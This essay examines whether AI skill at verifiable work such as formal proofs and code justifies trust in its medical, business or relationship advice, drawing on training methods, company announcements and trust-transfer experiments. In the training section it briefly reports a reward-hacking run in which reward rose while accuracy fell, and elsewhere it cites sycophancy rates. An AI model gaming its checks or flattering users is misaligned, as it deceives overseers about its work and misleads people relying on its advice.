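# Does AI skill at coding and mathematics earn trust in its advice?

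## Checkable work, uncheckable advice and warranted trust

People use chatbots for both skilled technical work and personal questions. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to fix a program that keeps crashing, then asks it whether to leave their spouse. They can test the fix within seconds by running the program to see if it crashes again. They have no such test for the advice about their marriage. Even five years later, when they know whether they stayed married and whether they are happy, they may still not know whether the advice was good.

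AI systems have real skill at mathematics and programming. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, had been open since the nineteenth century. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) counts it among 13 famous problems solved in 2026, all with AI, compared with about three a year solved without AI since 2015. In programming, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. Whether such success leads people to trust the same systems too much on illness, marriage, business and policy is a separate question, and the answer depends on what a person can check.

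### A scale of checkability

Several things prevent the advice about the spouse from being tested. The outcome comes late. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but would take years to evaluate across a population. The outcome also depends partly on luck, since sensible decisions sometimes end badly and foolish ones well. The person never sees what would have happened to the marriage if they had chosen differently. People also disagree about what a good result would be, so two friends with all the facts could still judge the decision differently.

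Economists draw a related distinction between verifiable and unverifiable information. Overcoming Bias' *What Info Is Verifiable?* gives the examples of whether it will rain in a city tomorrow and whether a person will feel discouraged. A court can establish whether it rained but not whether the person felt discouraged, so an insurer can write a contract on the rain, but nobody can write one on the discouragement.

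Tasks fall roughly in this order, from the most checkable to the least:

| Task | What can settle it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Proof-checking software, within hours or days | Whether the formal statement means what people intend |
| Code | Tests, within seconds or minutes | Faults that no test covers |
| Forecasting | The event itself, after days or years | Whether a single forecast was skilful or lucky |
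| Diagnosis | Sometimes a biopsy, a blood test or the course of the illness | Complaints that fade before anyone names them |
| Business strategy | For some parts, a trial of a price or an advertisement | Whether another strategy would have earned more |
| Public policy | For some parts, a pilot scheme with a comparison group | Effects at full scale, and whose interests should count |
| Relationship advice | Side facts, such as the legal rules on divorce | Most of what the person wanted to know |

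At the top of the scale, machines do nearly all the checking. Alpöge's proof runs to about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which software can verify every logical step, and no human has read it all. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers certified it within about a day. They checked that Lean's standard library stated the hypothesis correctly, that the files compiled, that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Only the first check rests mainly on human judgment, and experts in number theory had already done it. Rubinstein ran a separate check on University of Waterloo servers and posted the scripts so that anyone could repeat it (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

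So nobody needs to trust Claude to believe the theorem. That is a problem for anyone who takes the theorem as a reason to trust Claude about something else, because the feat that most impresses people never required them to take the system's word. The check also doesn't cover everything that mathematicians care about. In a declaration published by Tao (2026) in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 Fields Medal winners accept that AI can solve major open problems, but object that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding them.

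Code is only partly checkable. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, as one-sided because a failure is evidence that the code is wrong, while a pass shows only that the tests found no fault. For example, a repaired program may run all evening and still corrupt its records on 29 February if no test covered that date.

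Forecasting and diagnosis are also only partly checkable, for different reasons. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance may have been right even if it does not happen, so judging the forecaster takes a long record. A person who asks a chatbot for one forecast therefore learns little from the result about how well it forecasts, while a researcher who scores five hundred learns a lot. Many medical complaints clear up untreated, so a patient may follow bad advice, recover, and credit the advice. Even the question about the spouse has checkable parts, such as how long a divorce takes, and a chatbot that gets those right may seem trustworthy on the rest.

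### Why training favours what a machine can check

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then shape its behaviour in further training, and Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, sorts that work into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning the model imitates examples. In preference tuning it learns to satisfy a learned judge, usually a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards a program does the judging, for instance by running unit tests or comparing an answer with the known one. This third kind works as follows:

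1. The developer chooses a problem that comes with an automatic check.
2. The model writes a batch of attempts, say eight.
3. The checking program scores each attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure.
4. The training software compares each score with the batch average. If two attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass stands 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below.
5. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the passing attempts more probable and the failing ones less so, then moves to the next problem.

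That is a simplified form of group relative policy optimization, the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general goal, which amounts to maximising

E[verify(y, y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the model's answers y against the reference answers y*. The second is a penalty, of strength β, for drifting too far from π_ref, the model before this training. If all eight attempts fail, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) identifies this scarcity of positive signals as a main difficulty of the method.

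The check can give the wrong result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a model may solve a mathematics problem but lose the point because it wrote the answer in an unexpected format. A model may also find a way to pass without being right. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Still, no person has to read the attempts, so the loop can run on an enormous scale.

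The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that verifiability is now the best predictor of what AI can do well, because it determines how far a system can "practice" a task. Practice requires an environment that is resettable, efficient (it allows many attempts) and rewardable (Karpathy, quoted in Willison, 2025). A marriage meets none of these conditions, because nobody can restart it, try it many ways and score the results.

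Wei turns the same idea into a "verifier's law", by which the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei calls a task verifiable when people agree on what a good solution is and when checks take seconds, can run many at once, track quality with little noise, and can rank better and worse answers. "Proportional" is more a slogan than a measurement. These criteria match the obstacles to checking advice, except that Wei doesn't include being able to see what would have happened under a different choice, perhaps because a programmer can always run the other version too.

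For questions like the one about the spouse, developers have to use other signals. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* concludes that human preferences remain necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, calls these "fuzzy tasks" and notes that it is hard to supply consistent training signals for them. Preference training rewards an answer that raters like, whether or not it would serve the person five years later.

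Some evidence of the resulting gap comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which included work calling for judgment in its latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks come from research, so they are weak evidence about personal advice. The results also don't show whether practice on checkable tasks improves performance on uncheckable ones, which depends on how strongly different abilities are correlated.

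Researchers call such unevenness jagged capability, meaning that performance varies sharply between tasks that look similar or equally hard to people. It also occurs within programming. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimated success rates as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, though an outsider would probably call both tasks "coding".

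### Trust, reliance and transfer

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that covers autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the act of using what the system produces. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. The person with the failing marriage might trust the chatbot's advice but lack the nerve to follow it, or might follow advice they distrust because no one else is awake to talk to.

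Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when trust falls short. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, though the controllers could have helped. Lee and See also say that trust has high functional specificity when it follows the capability of each function separately, and low specificity when one level of trust covers the whole machine. If a system is much better at some functions than others, a single level of trust will be too high for some functions or too low for others.

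They also distinguish three bases for trust: performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). People draw inferences from one to another, which suggests how trust in a chatbot's code could lead to trust in its advice. A user who sees the program run might infer that the chatbot reasons well and therefore expect sound advice. That inference may be reasonable, but a working program is poor evidence about purpose, and someone seeking advice on a marriage has reason to care whether the chatbot was built to help or to please.

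Jonker and Tielman point out that appropriate trust in AI has no single accepted definition. Here, warranted trust means trust that matches how reliable the system is at the task, given the available evidence, so a lucky guess about a chatbot's reliability does not count. Trust transfer is a change in trust in a system at one task caused by evidence about its performance at another, and it can also be warranted.

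An invented example shows how much success at coding can raise trust in advice. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of chatbot. Strong ones get 90% of programming requests right and give sound personal advice 70% of the time, while weak ones manage 50% at both. A user who cannot tell which kind they are using should expect sound advice 60% of the time. The chatbot then fixes five programs in a row. The probability of this is 0.9⁵, about 0.59, for a strong chatbot and 0.5⁵, about 0.03, for a weak one, so the chance that this one is strong rises from 50% to about 95%. The user should now expect sound advice about 69% of the time (0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 50%).

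The five working programs should therefore raise the user's trust in the chatbot's advice by nine points, from 60% to 69%. Raising it to 90%, the strong chatbot's success rate at programming, would be too much. The increase depends entirely on the assumed link between programming skill and sound advice. If both kinds of chatbot gave equally sound advice, the five working programs would justify no change.

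A user can also overtrust advice without transferring too much trust from programming. Suppose a user starts at 85% because the chatbot writes soothingly, and stays at 85% after the five repairs. The programming did not contribute to that user's overtrust.

### The argument in four premises

The worry that skill at code and mathematics breeds too much trust in advice rests on four claims:

1. Companies and the press present checkable skill to the public as general intelligence.
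2. People carry belief in that skill over to other tasks.
3. They then rely on advice whose errors do not come back to correct them.
4. The advice is less reliable than they believe.

The first claim is about publicity for results such as the Riemann proof. Announcements that move from a theorem to broad talk of intelligence would support it. Evidence against it would include announcements that state the limits of the result, or audiences who take the news to be about mathematics alone. A weaker form of the argument could still hold without this claim, since a programmer who watches a chatbot fix code all day can be impressed without any publicity.

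The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and other findings are easily mistaken for support for it. Even a survey that found high trust in chatbots on medicine would not test the premise, because that trust could come from fluent prose, convenience or good past advice. A better test would be an experiment that varies only what people learn about a system's coding or mathematics and then measures their trust in its advice. A rise in trust would show transfer, but not whether the rise exceeded what the evidence warranted. If trust did not change, that would count against the premise, provided the study was large enough to detect a change.

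To test the third claim, researchers need records of what people do, since people may praise advice they never follow. Evidence that people act on wrong advice and never find out would support the claim. Evidence that they check the chatbot's answer with a doctor or a friend before acting, or that they discover errors and then trust it less, would weigh against it.

Testing the fourth premise requires measuring, on the same task, how reliable people think the advice is and how reliable it turns out to be. If the advice is at least as reliable as people think, the premise fails, and heavy reliance may be sensible. This premise is in tension with the third, because the harder advice is to check, the harder it is for anyone to show that it is bad. Researchers can partly overcome this by using information the user lacks. They can pose medical cases whose diagnosis doctors have already confirmed,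 or randomly assign thousands of people to receive advice or go without and compare the two groups later. Such a trial estimates the average effect of the advice, even though no participant learns what would have happened to them in the other group. It cannot settle which outcomes should count as good, which may be most of the dispute when the advice is about a marriage.

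## How olympiad and benchmark wins are presented to the public

Companies and the press sometimes present skill at mathematics as general intelligence, but the breadth of their claims has not matched the size of the achievements. OpenAI made its broadest claims in August 2025, when it launched the chatbot model GPT-5. Thirteen months later, it announced a far greater mathematical result in much narrower terms.

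### The olympiad golds of July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school pupils two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems with written proofs. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six and earned 35 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. Of the 630 students, 26 did better, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). IMO coordinators graded Google's answers. OpenAI did not enter the contest, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), and had three former medallists grade its answers.

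OpenAI's staff announced the result in posts on X, several of which Willison (2025) reproduces in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The researcher Alexander Wei (not the Wei of the "verifier's law") credited "general-purpose reinforcement learning" rather than a method built for the contest. Sam Altman, the chief executive, linked the result to general intelligence in a post that LatestLY (2025) embedded, calling the work "part of our main push towards general intelligence". He was describing the company's goal rather than what the model could already do.

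In a longer extract on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Altman also wrote that OpenAI wanted to "set accurate expectations". He said that the olympiad model was experimental and that the company would not release anything as good at mathematics for many months. Anyone who asked ChatGPT for advice that summer was therefore using a different model from the one in the headlines.

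Another OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, wrote that the team's new techniques made language models much better at "hard-to-verify tasks". Brown was comparing olympiad proofs with the AIME, an American contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a program can mark it instantly. Olympiad proofs run to pages and take experts hours to grade, but the experts do end up agreeing, and OpenAI's three graders reached a unanimous verdict on each proof. A reader might take "hard-to-verify tasks" to include advice, but three marriage counsellors would be less likely to agree on whether a piece of advice was good.

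The research group Epoch AI doubted that the medals showed much new ability. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any a system had solved. On the easiest problem, the models used paragraphs of algebra for a step that a human coach explained in one sentence, apparently because they couldn't picture the figure. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, since each model had a single submission and left no logical gaps. No program can mark this kind of work, but people can recognise a correct answer when they see it. That supports part of Brown's claim, though it is less relevant to marriage advice, because people may not recognise good advice when they see it.

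Google DeepMind kept its announcement almost entirely to mathematics. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) disclose that the team gave the model extra training on theorem-proving data, along with a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems. This makes the medal weaker evidence of general ability. They also note that the International Mathematical Olympiad checked the answers but did not validate the system that produced them. Even so, they close by looking ahead to such systems advancing knowledge "on the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people).

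Some coverage made bolder claims than the announcements did. A Reuters report carried by TechCentral opened by placing the medals in a race to build "systems that can rival human intelligence". Scientific American said that the OpenAI team wanted a model that could handle ambiguity and nuance, and that AGI requires these skills. In the interview that followed, Wei said only that the team used general methods "in the hope that they'll also apply to domains beyond math". Wei also said that current models did not reliably know when they didn't know, which matters more than the medal to a person seeking advice. Wei wished that a model could admit ignorance on everyday questions, the way the olympiad model did when it left the sixth problem blank.

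Other outlets were less enthusiastic. Tuoi Tre News' *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) led with the five students who got full marks, and Jackson's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* (2025) reported doubts about whether OpenAI could claim the medal.

### GPT-5 as a PhD-level expert

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes the new model as "much smarter across the board" and cites benchmark scores as evidence, including 94.6% on the 2025 AIME (a mathematics competition), 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified (a test of repairs to real software), and 46.2% on HealthBench Hard (which scores answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors). Readers can't compare these percentages directly because the tests differ in difficulty. The phrase "across the board" implies that the model improved in every area but doesn't indicate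 how good it is in any of them.

At the launch, Altman went further, comparing GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to "a legitimate Ph.D-level expert in anything, any area you need" (quoted by Smith, 2025, in *Fortune*). Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*, quotes Altman as telling journalists the day before that the model "really feels like" such an expert. That was a slightly weaker claim, since a chatbot can feel like an expert and still be wrong. A month earlier, Elon Musk had called the rival chatbot Grok "better than PhD level in everything", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*.

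This is the best case for the first premise, but an imperfect one, because OpenAI had also tested GPT-5 on health and on an internal benchmark of knowledge work in more than 40 occupations, including law and sales. On that benchmark, the model matched or beat experts in about half the cases. These wider tests gave the claim of broad expertise some support, though matching experts about half the time is well short of expertise in "anything".

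OpenAI's *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025), which pitches the model to businesses, lists "advanced math" among the earlier breakthroughs in "frontier intelligence" that it says GPT-5 unites and exceeds. It presents the model as a step towards "placing intelligence at the center of every business". OpenAI thus treats mathematical skill as part of a general intelligence, which it then offers to a bank or a retailer for whatever it needs.

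OpenAI described GPT-5 as more like "a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence" than earlier models were. In the terms of Lee and See's review of trust in automation, a PhD suggests good performance and a friend suggests good purpose. High mathematics scores are some evidence of good performance but almost none of good purpose. OpenAI tested for flattery separately and reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to elicit them, down from 14.5%.

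The same announcement stated that ChatGPT "does not replace a medical professional". Three days before the launch, OpenAI had also limited relationship advice in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). Under that policy, when a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and weigh pros and cons rather than give a verdict. But OpenAI gave its reason as "guiding—not deciding", which concerns who should make the choice. A user could read that policy and still believe that the chatbot knew the right answer and was withholding it.

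Journalists differed in how critically they reported the PhD comparison. Goldman repeated it without disputing it and asked whether the model would keep OpenAI ahead of its rivals. The BBC put "PhD level" in quotation marks, quoted the ethicist Carissa Véliz's suspicion that the launch might be "mostly marketing", and included its correspondent's view that the model was more evolution than revolution. It also reported the break-up policy. A commentary from the University of Edinburgh disputed the comparison outright, arguing that GPT-5 still could not determine whether its own statements were accurate.

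### The open problems of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the company released a version that proof-checking software could verify. The opening of *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) keeps to the equations and the proof, describes the wider aim as helping scientists advance research, and does not use Altman's phrase "expert in anything".

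OpenAI presented its Navier-Stokes result as evidence of its AI's progress as well as a piece of mathematics. In a statement quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company said it published the result because it wanted to "report on the substantial progress" of its AI.

OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six Millennium problems then open, and it solved one, Navier–Stokes. "We didn't expect it to solve any," Brown said. The effort grew to as many as 10,000 copies working at once for about 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages at a cost of millions of dollars. A person asking a chatbot about their marriage gets one copy of a weaker model for perhaps a minute. If they trust its answer because of the Navier–Stokes result, they are assuming that skill carries over to a different system as well as a different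 task.

Major outlets mostly kept their headlines and summaries to mathematics, and none of the headlines cited here promised that AI would give wiser advice. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explained the equations and mentioned a controversy. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*, also kept to mathematics. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), a reprint from *The New York Times*, reported that mathematicians were divided between excitement and worry about human understanding. When OpenAI released hundreds more results in October, Cawley (2026), in *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*, led with experts' fears of long-run problems.

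*What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026) responds to unnamed commentators who took the proofs as evidence that superintelligence was near and that AI would soon "solve physics" and cure cancer. Frank, an astrophysicist, fully accepts that the proofs are an achievement, but argues that mathematics suits machines because, like chess, it runs on formal rules, whereas scientists have to do experiments and cannot derive mountains or societies from axioms. This objection also applies to advice, since problems in a marriage don't follow formal rules either. Frank understates how hard the mathematics is, though. Chess and proof both have formal rules, but the difficulty in each lies in choosing among an enormous number of legal steps. Frank also asserts that AI is bad at understanding context, but the essay gives no measurements to support this.

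The 25 Fields medallists whose declaration Tao published in September objected to AI companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark at all. They also complained that companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly or credited earlier work. In the past, they wrote, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight. Some of the public's reaction may come from having learned from human mathematicians that anyone who solves such a problem must understand something deeply, an inference the medallists argue is no longer safe. They saw similar problems facing other scientific and creative professions, and perhaps all of humanity, but they made no claim about trust in advice.

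### Progress in mathematics as evidence of wider progress

A good reply to these critics is that progress in mathematics is evidence about AI in general. Researchers at both OpenAI and Google expected the olympiad models' reasoning to spread to other fields, according to TechCentral. That same week, Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician at Brown University and visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that AI was less than a year from helping mathematicians solve open research problems, and 2026 showed he was right. But Jung was predicting from mathematics to harder mathematics, which is a shorter step than from mathematics to advice about medicine or marriage.

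Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He gives the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason.

This is a reasonable kind of inference, but its strength depends on how closely different abilities improve together, and it concerns future systems. Someone could accept Patel's forecast in full and still have no reason to follow a chatbot's advice today, just as they could expect a gifted medical student to become a fine surgeon without wanting that student to operate on them yet. Patel could also be wrong about 2030 even if today's chatbots already give decent advice. Announcements that describe a result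 as a step towards general intelligence make it easy to confuse future ability with current ability, because "on the path to" doesn't indicate how far along the current product is.

### Whether AI news raises trust

All this concerns what companies and journalists say. Whether it changes what people trust is a separate matter, and the closest experiment points, if anywhere, the other way. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, surveyed 1,491 adults from a nationally representative American panel in March and April 2024. They randomly assigned 744 people to read about advances in AI and 747 to read about other scientific advances. Everyone read three paragraphs, one for each domain:

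| Domain | AI text | Other science text | Trust in the AI advance, relative to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistics | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do with language | Babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 standard deviations lower |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images | mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 lower |
| Personal relationships | Companion chatbots such as Replika | The brain chemistry of romantic love | 1.22 lower |

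After each text, readers rated on a five-point scale whether they trusted the advance "based on the information provided". They also rated how well they understood it, whether it could benefit humanity, and how afraid and excited it made them. Those four ratings statistically accounted for about 90% of the trust gap in medicine, 64% in relationships and 46% in linguistics. Because readers gave all the ratings together, these results cannot show whether fear lowered trust or low trust raised fear. The trust gap was wider among women than men in all three domains, while prior awareness of AI or science made no difference.

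The linguistics text is the closest to a company's boast. It describes ChatGPT as having abilities that range from explaining quantum mechanics to writing full research papers, but readers still trusted it much less than the finding about babies. The relationships result is harder to interpret because one text is about a product that keeps lonely people company and the other is about a discovery in the brain. People might well trust the discovery more even if no AI were involved.

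A larger problem is that the experiment had no control group that read nothing, and it did not measure participants' trust in AI beforehand. Suppose people who read about AI gave an average trust rating of 3.0 and people who read about science gave 3.8. The news raised the AI readers' trust if they would have said 2.5 beforehand and lowered it if they would have said 3.5, but the gap between the groups is 0.8 either way. So the experiment shows that people trust AI advances less than other advances, but not whether AI news raises or lowers their trust in AI. It also used no text about mathematics and did not ask participants whether they would take a chatbot's advice.

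Nikolova and Angrisani also write that news coverage of AI is "mostly neutral" in *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, a Brookings summary for a general audience. "Neutral" here refers to tone, and a neutral story can still treat a mathematics medal as a step towards human-level intelligence, as the Reuters report did.

Publicity about mathematics or coding has not been shown to raise trust in AI advice. Researchers could test this by giving one group a plain report of the Navier–Stokes proof, a second group the same report with an added line about general intelligence, and a third group no AI news. They would then ask everyone how far they would trust a chatbot on a medical or personal question. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of the presentation, and comparing them with the third would show whether the news had any effect.

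## How belief in an AI's accuracy carries from one task to the next

People also learn about a chatbot by using it, and watching it fix five programs is better evidence of its coding ability than any headline. According to the second premise, the belief they form this way spreads to other tasks. Experiments support a modest version of this premise, in which people carry part of their belief in an AI's accuracy from one task to the next, mostly between tasks they see as alike. It is much less certain that belief also spreads from coding to advice.

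### One assistant, three tasks

The most direct test comes from Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They gave 240 American adults the same simulated assistant for three tasks: judging whether a sentence was grammatical, planning a one-day trip, and answering questions about pictures. The assistant's answers came from a script that made it right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, 7,200 rounds in all, and took the tasks in random order. Each round went as follows:

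1. The participant chose whether to answer the question or let the assistant answer it.
2. The screen showed the correct answer beside the assistant's answer, along with the participant's own if they had given one.
3. The participant estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the assistant was to get the next question right.

Participants also gave an estimate at the start of each task, before they had seen the assistant attempt it. Biswas and colleagues compared this starting belief with the same person's belief at the end of the previous task. Each person changed task twice, which gave 480 comparisons.

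People's last belief about the assistant's accuracy on grammar predicted their first belief about its accuracy on pictures, so they did not judge each task separately. For every 10 points higher a person's belief was at the end of one task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next (a coefficient of 0.296). A simpler regression gave 4.3 points.

Participants also expected the assistant to be about equally accurate at all three tasks. After the regression controlled for the previous belief, average starting beliefs for the three tasks were within 3 points of one another, although the scripted accuracies differed by up to 60 points. But participants were unlikely to guess those accuracies, because few people who have used a chatbot would expect it to be worst at grammar.

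### Carryover or habit

The 3-point figure partly compares different people, and people use a scale from 0 to 100 differently. If Ana rates every AI near 80 and Ben rates every AI near 50, whatever they have just seen, Ana's rating will be higher than Ben's both at the end of the first task and at the start of the second. A regression on their ratings would show carryover even though the first task had no effect on how either of them rated the AI in the second.

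Biswas and colleagues found that people do differ in this way. Each extra point on a five-point measure of general trust in automation went with a starting belief 8.4 points higher. They checked that the carryover survived an adjustment for AI literacy and for how much people enjoy thinking, but the adjustment left out general trust, which predicted starting beliefs more strongly than either. Their appendix contains two further estimates, which give a very different picture:

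| What the regression uses to predict the starting belief | Rise in starting belief per 10 points |
|---|---|
| Belief after the previous task | 4.3 |
| The same, with a partial allowance for each person's usual level | 3.0 |
| The same, comparing each person only with themselves | 0.4, not distinguishable from zero |
| The assistant's true accuracy at the previous task | 0.9 |

The 0.4 is probably too low, so it is weak evidence against the main finding. Suppose someone begins their second task unusually optimistic. They will tend to end it optimistic too, then begin the third task at their usual level. Their high final belief on the second task is then followed by a fall in starting belief, which pulls the estimate down. With only two changes of task per person, this distortion can be large. The 3.0 is probably too high, because it adjusts for each person's usual level on the assumption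 that this level is unrelated to the belief they bring from the previous task. For Ana and Ben, the two are closely related.

The effect of true accuracy is the best supported of the four, because task order was random and rating habits can't explain it. Participants who had just done the picture questions, where the assistant got 90% right, began the next task with ratings about 5 points higher than those who had just watched it get 30% of the grammar questions right. That is a small change for a 60-point difference in performance. A single first experience could have a larger effect, since by the third task everyone had already done the other two and only their order differed. Accuracy also may not have been the cause. Only the picture task had 90% accuracy, so participants may have been impressed that an AI could interpret a photograph.

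When Biswas and colleagues put true accuracy and final belief into one regression, true accuracy added almost nothing (0.018). They take this to mean that performance matters only through the impression it makes. That is plausible, but it doesn't make performance unimportant. If good performance raises belief and belief then carries over to the next task, performance will add nothing to a regression that holds belief fixed.

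### Which tasks people connect

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) covered 79 tasks from standard AI benchmarks, with subjects that included mathematics, law and moral philosophy. They wanted to estimate what they call the human generalization function, which is a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly, given how it answered a different one. Respondents first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to get a question right. They then saw its answer to another question and could revise their estimate. Because this method compares each person's two estimates, a habit of giving high or low ratings can't explain the changes.

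In a pilot survey with random pairs of questions, most people did not change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues then steered the survey towards pairs that their software predicted would change people's minds, and collected 18,972 judgments. These judgments are therefore good evidence of which links people make between questions, but not of how often they make them.

Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on the survey to predict when an AI's answer to one question would change people's belief about how it would do on another. Given one pair of questions that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the AI's first answer was right. BERT predicted, for instance, that a wrong answer about chemistry would lower people's confidence in the AI on metabolism, while a right answer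 about a television sitcom would not change their confidence in its arithmetic. It also predicted that people would revise their belief 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Successes, which are the worry with coding and advice, therefore seem to change beliefs about other tasks less often than failures do.

The two experiments gave people very different amounts of evidence, so these results may not conflict with carryover between grammar and travel plans as much as they seem to. A single answer might justify a change of half a point, and most people won't bother to revise an estimate by so little. Ten answers, each shown beside the correct one, give them much more evidence.

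Vafa and colleagues also argue that a more capable model can serve its users worse. They imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users soon learn to ask the first model only for arithmetic, and they get right answers. Users of the second conclude that it can do any mathematics, so they ask it about single-variable calculus and get wrong answers.

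To see whether this happens with real models, they scored each answer by

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's belief that it would be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They then averaged and rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1. When α is 1, right and wrong answers count equally, and GPT-4 came first of eight models with 0.569. When α is 99, which suits a user who acts only if at least 99% sure, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, behind the much smaller Alpaca on 0.392.

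That reversal is the basis for their conclusion that larger models do worse where mistakes are serious, but the evidence for it is thin. With so much weight on wrong answers, a model's score is close to the average doubt people would have felt about its mistakes. People would have doubted GPT-4's mistakes only about one percentage point less than Alpaca's. BERT predicted these beliefs for a sample of 500 pairs of questions, rather than people rating them directly. GPT-4 still came first for a user who needed to be 90% sure. All eight models are now long out of date.

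One mistaken inference in the survey was about moral judgment, which is close to advice. Llama-2, another of the eight, correctly answered that the philosopher David Hume based morality on sympathy. People who saw that answer became more confident that Llama-2 could tell which was clearly wrong, stabbing someone or taking away a son's games because he had skipped school. It got that question wrong. The respondents seem to have treated knowledge of Hume's views as evidence of the ability to judge a situation, which is a different skill.

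Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, found that similarity between tasks mattered for robots too. They tested 32 people with a household robot and a simulated self-driving car. In each setting, participants watched the machine either succeed or fail at two tasks of one category, such as picking up objects. Before and after, they rated their trust in it at three other tasks on a seven-point scale. For the household robot, final trust in other tasks of the same category differed from trust in the task they had just watched by only 0.28 points, compared with 1.78 points for tasks of the other category, such as finding its way around a room.

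Trust in the other category also changed, though by less, and Soh and colleagues take this as a sign that trust carries over from one category to the other. But they measured only the size of each change, not its direction. If one person drifts from 5 to 6 and another from 5 to 4 for no reason, the average change by this measure is 1, not 0. An average above zero is therefore weak evidence that success in one category raised trust in the other.

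They also found that success at a difficult task raised trust in performance on easier tasks more than success at an easy task raised trust in performance on harder ones. This would matter if people think that giving advice is easier than proving theorems.

### When carryover is rational

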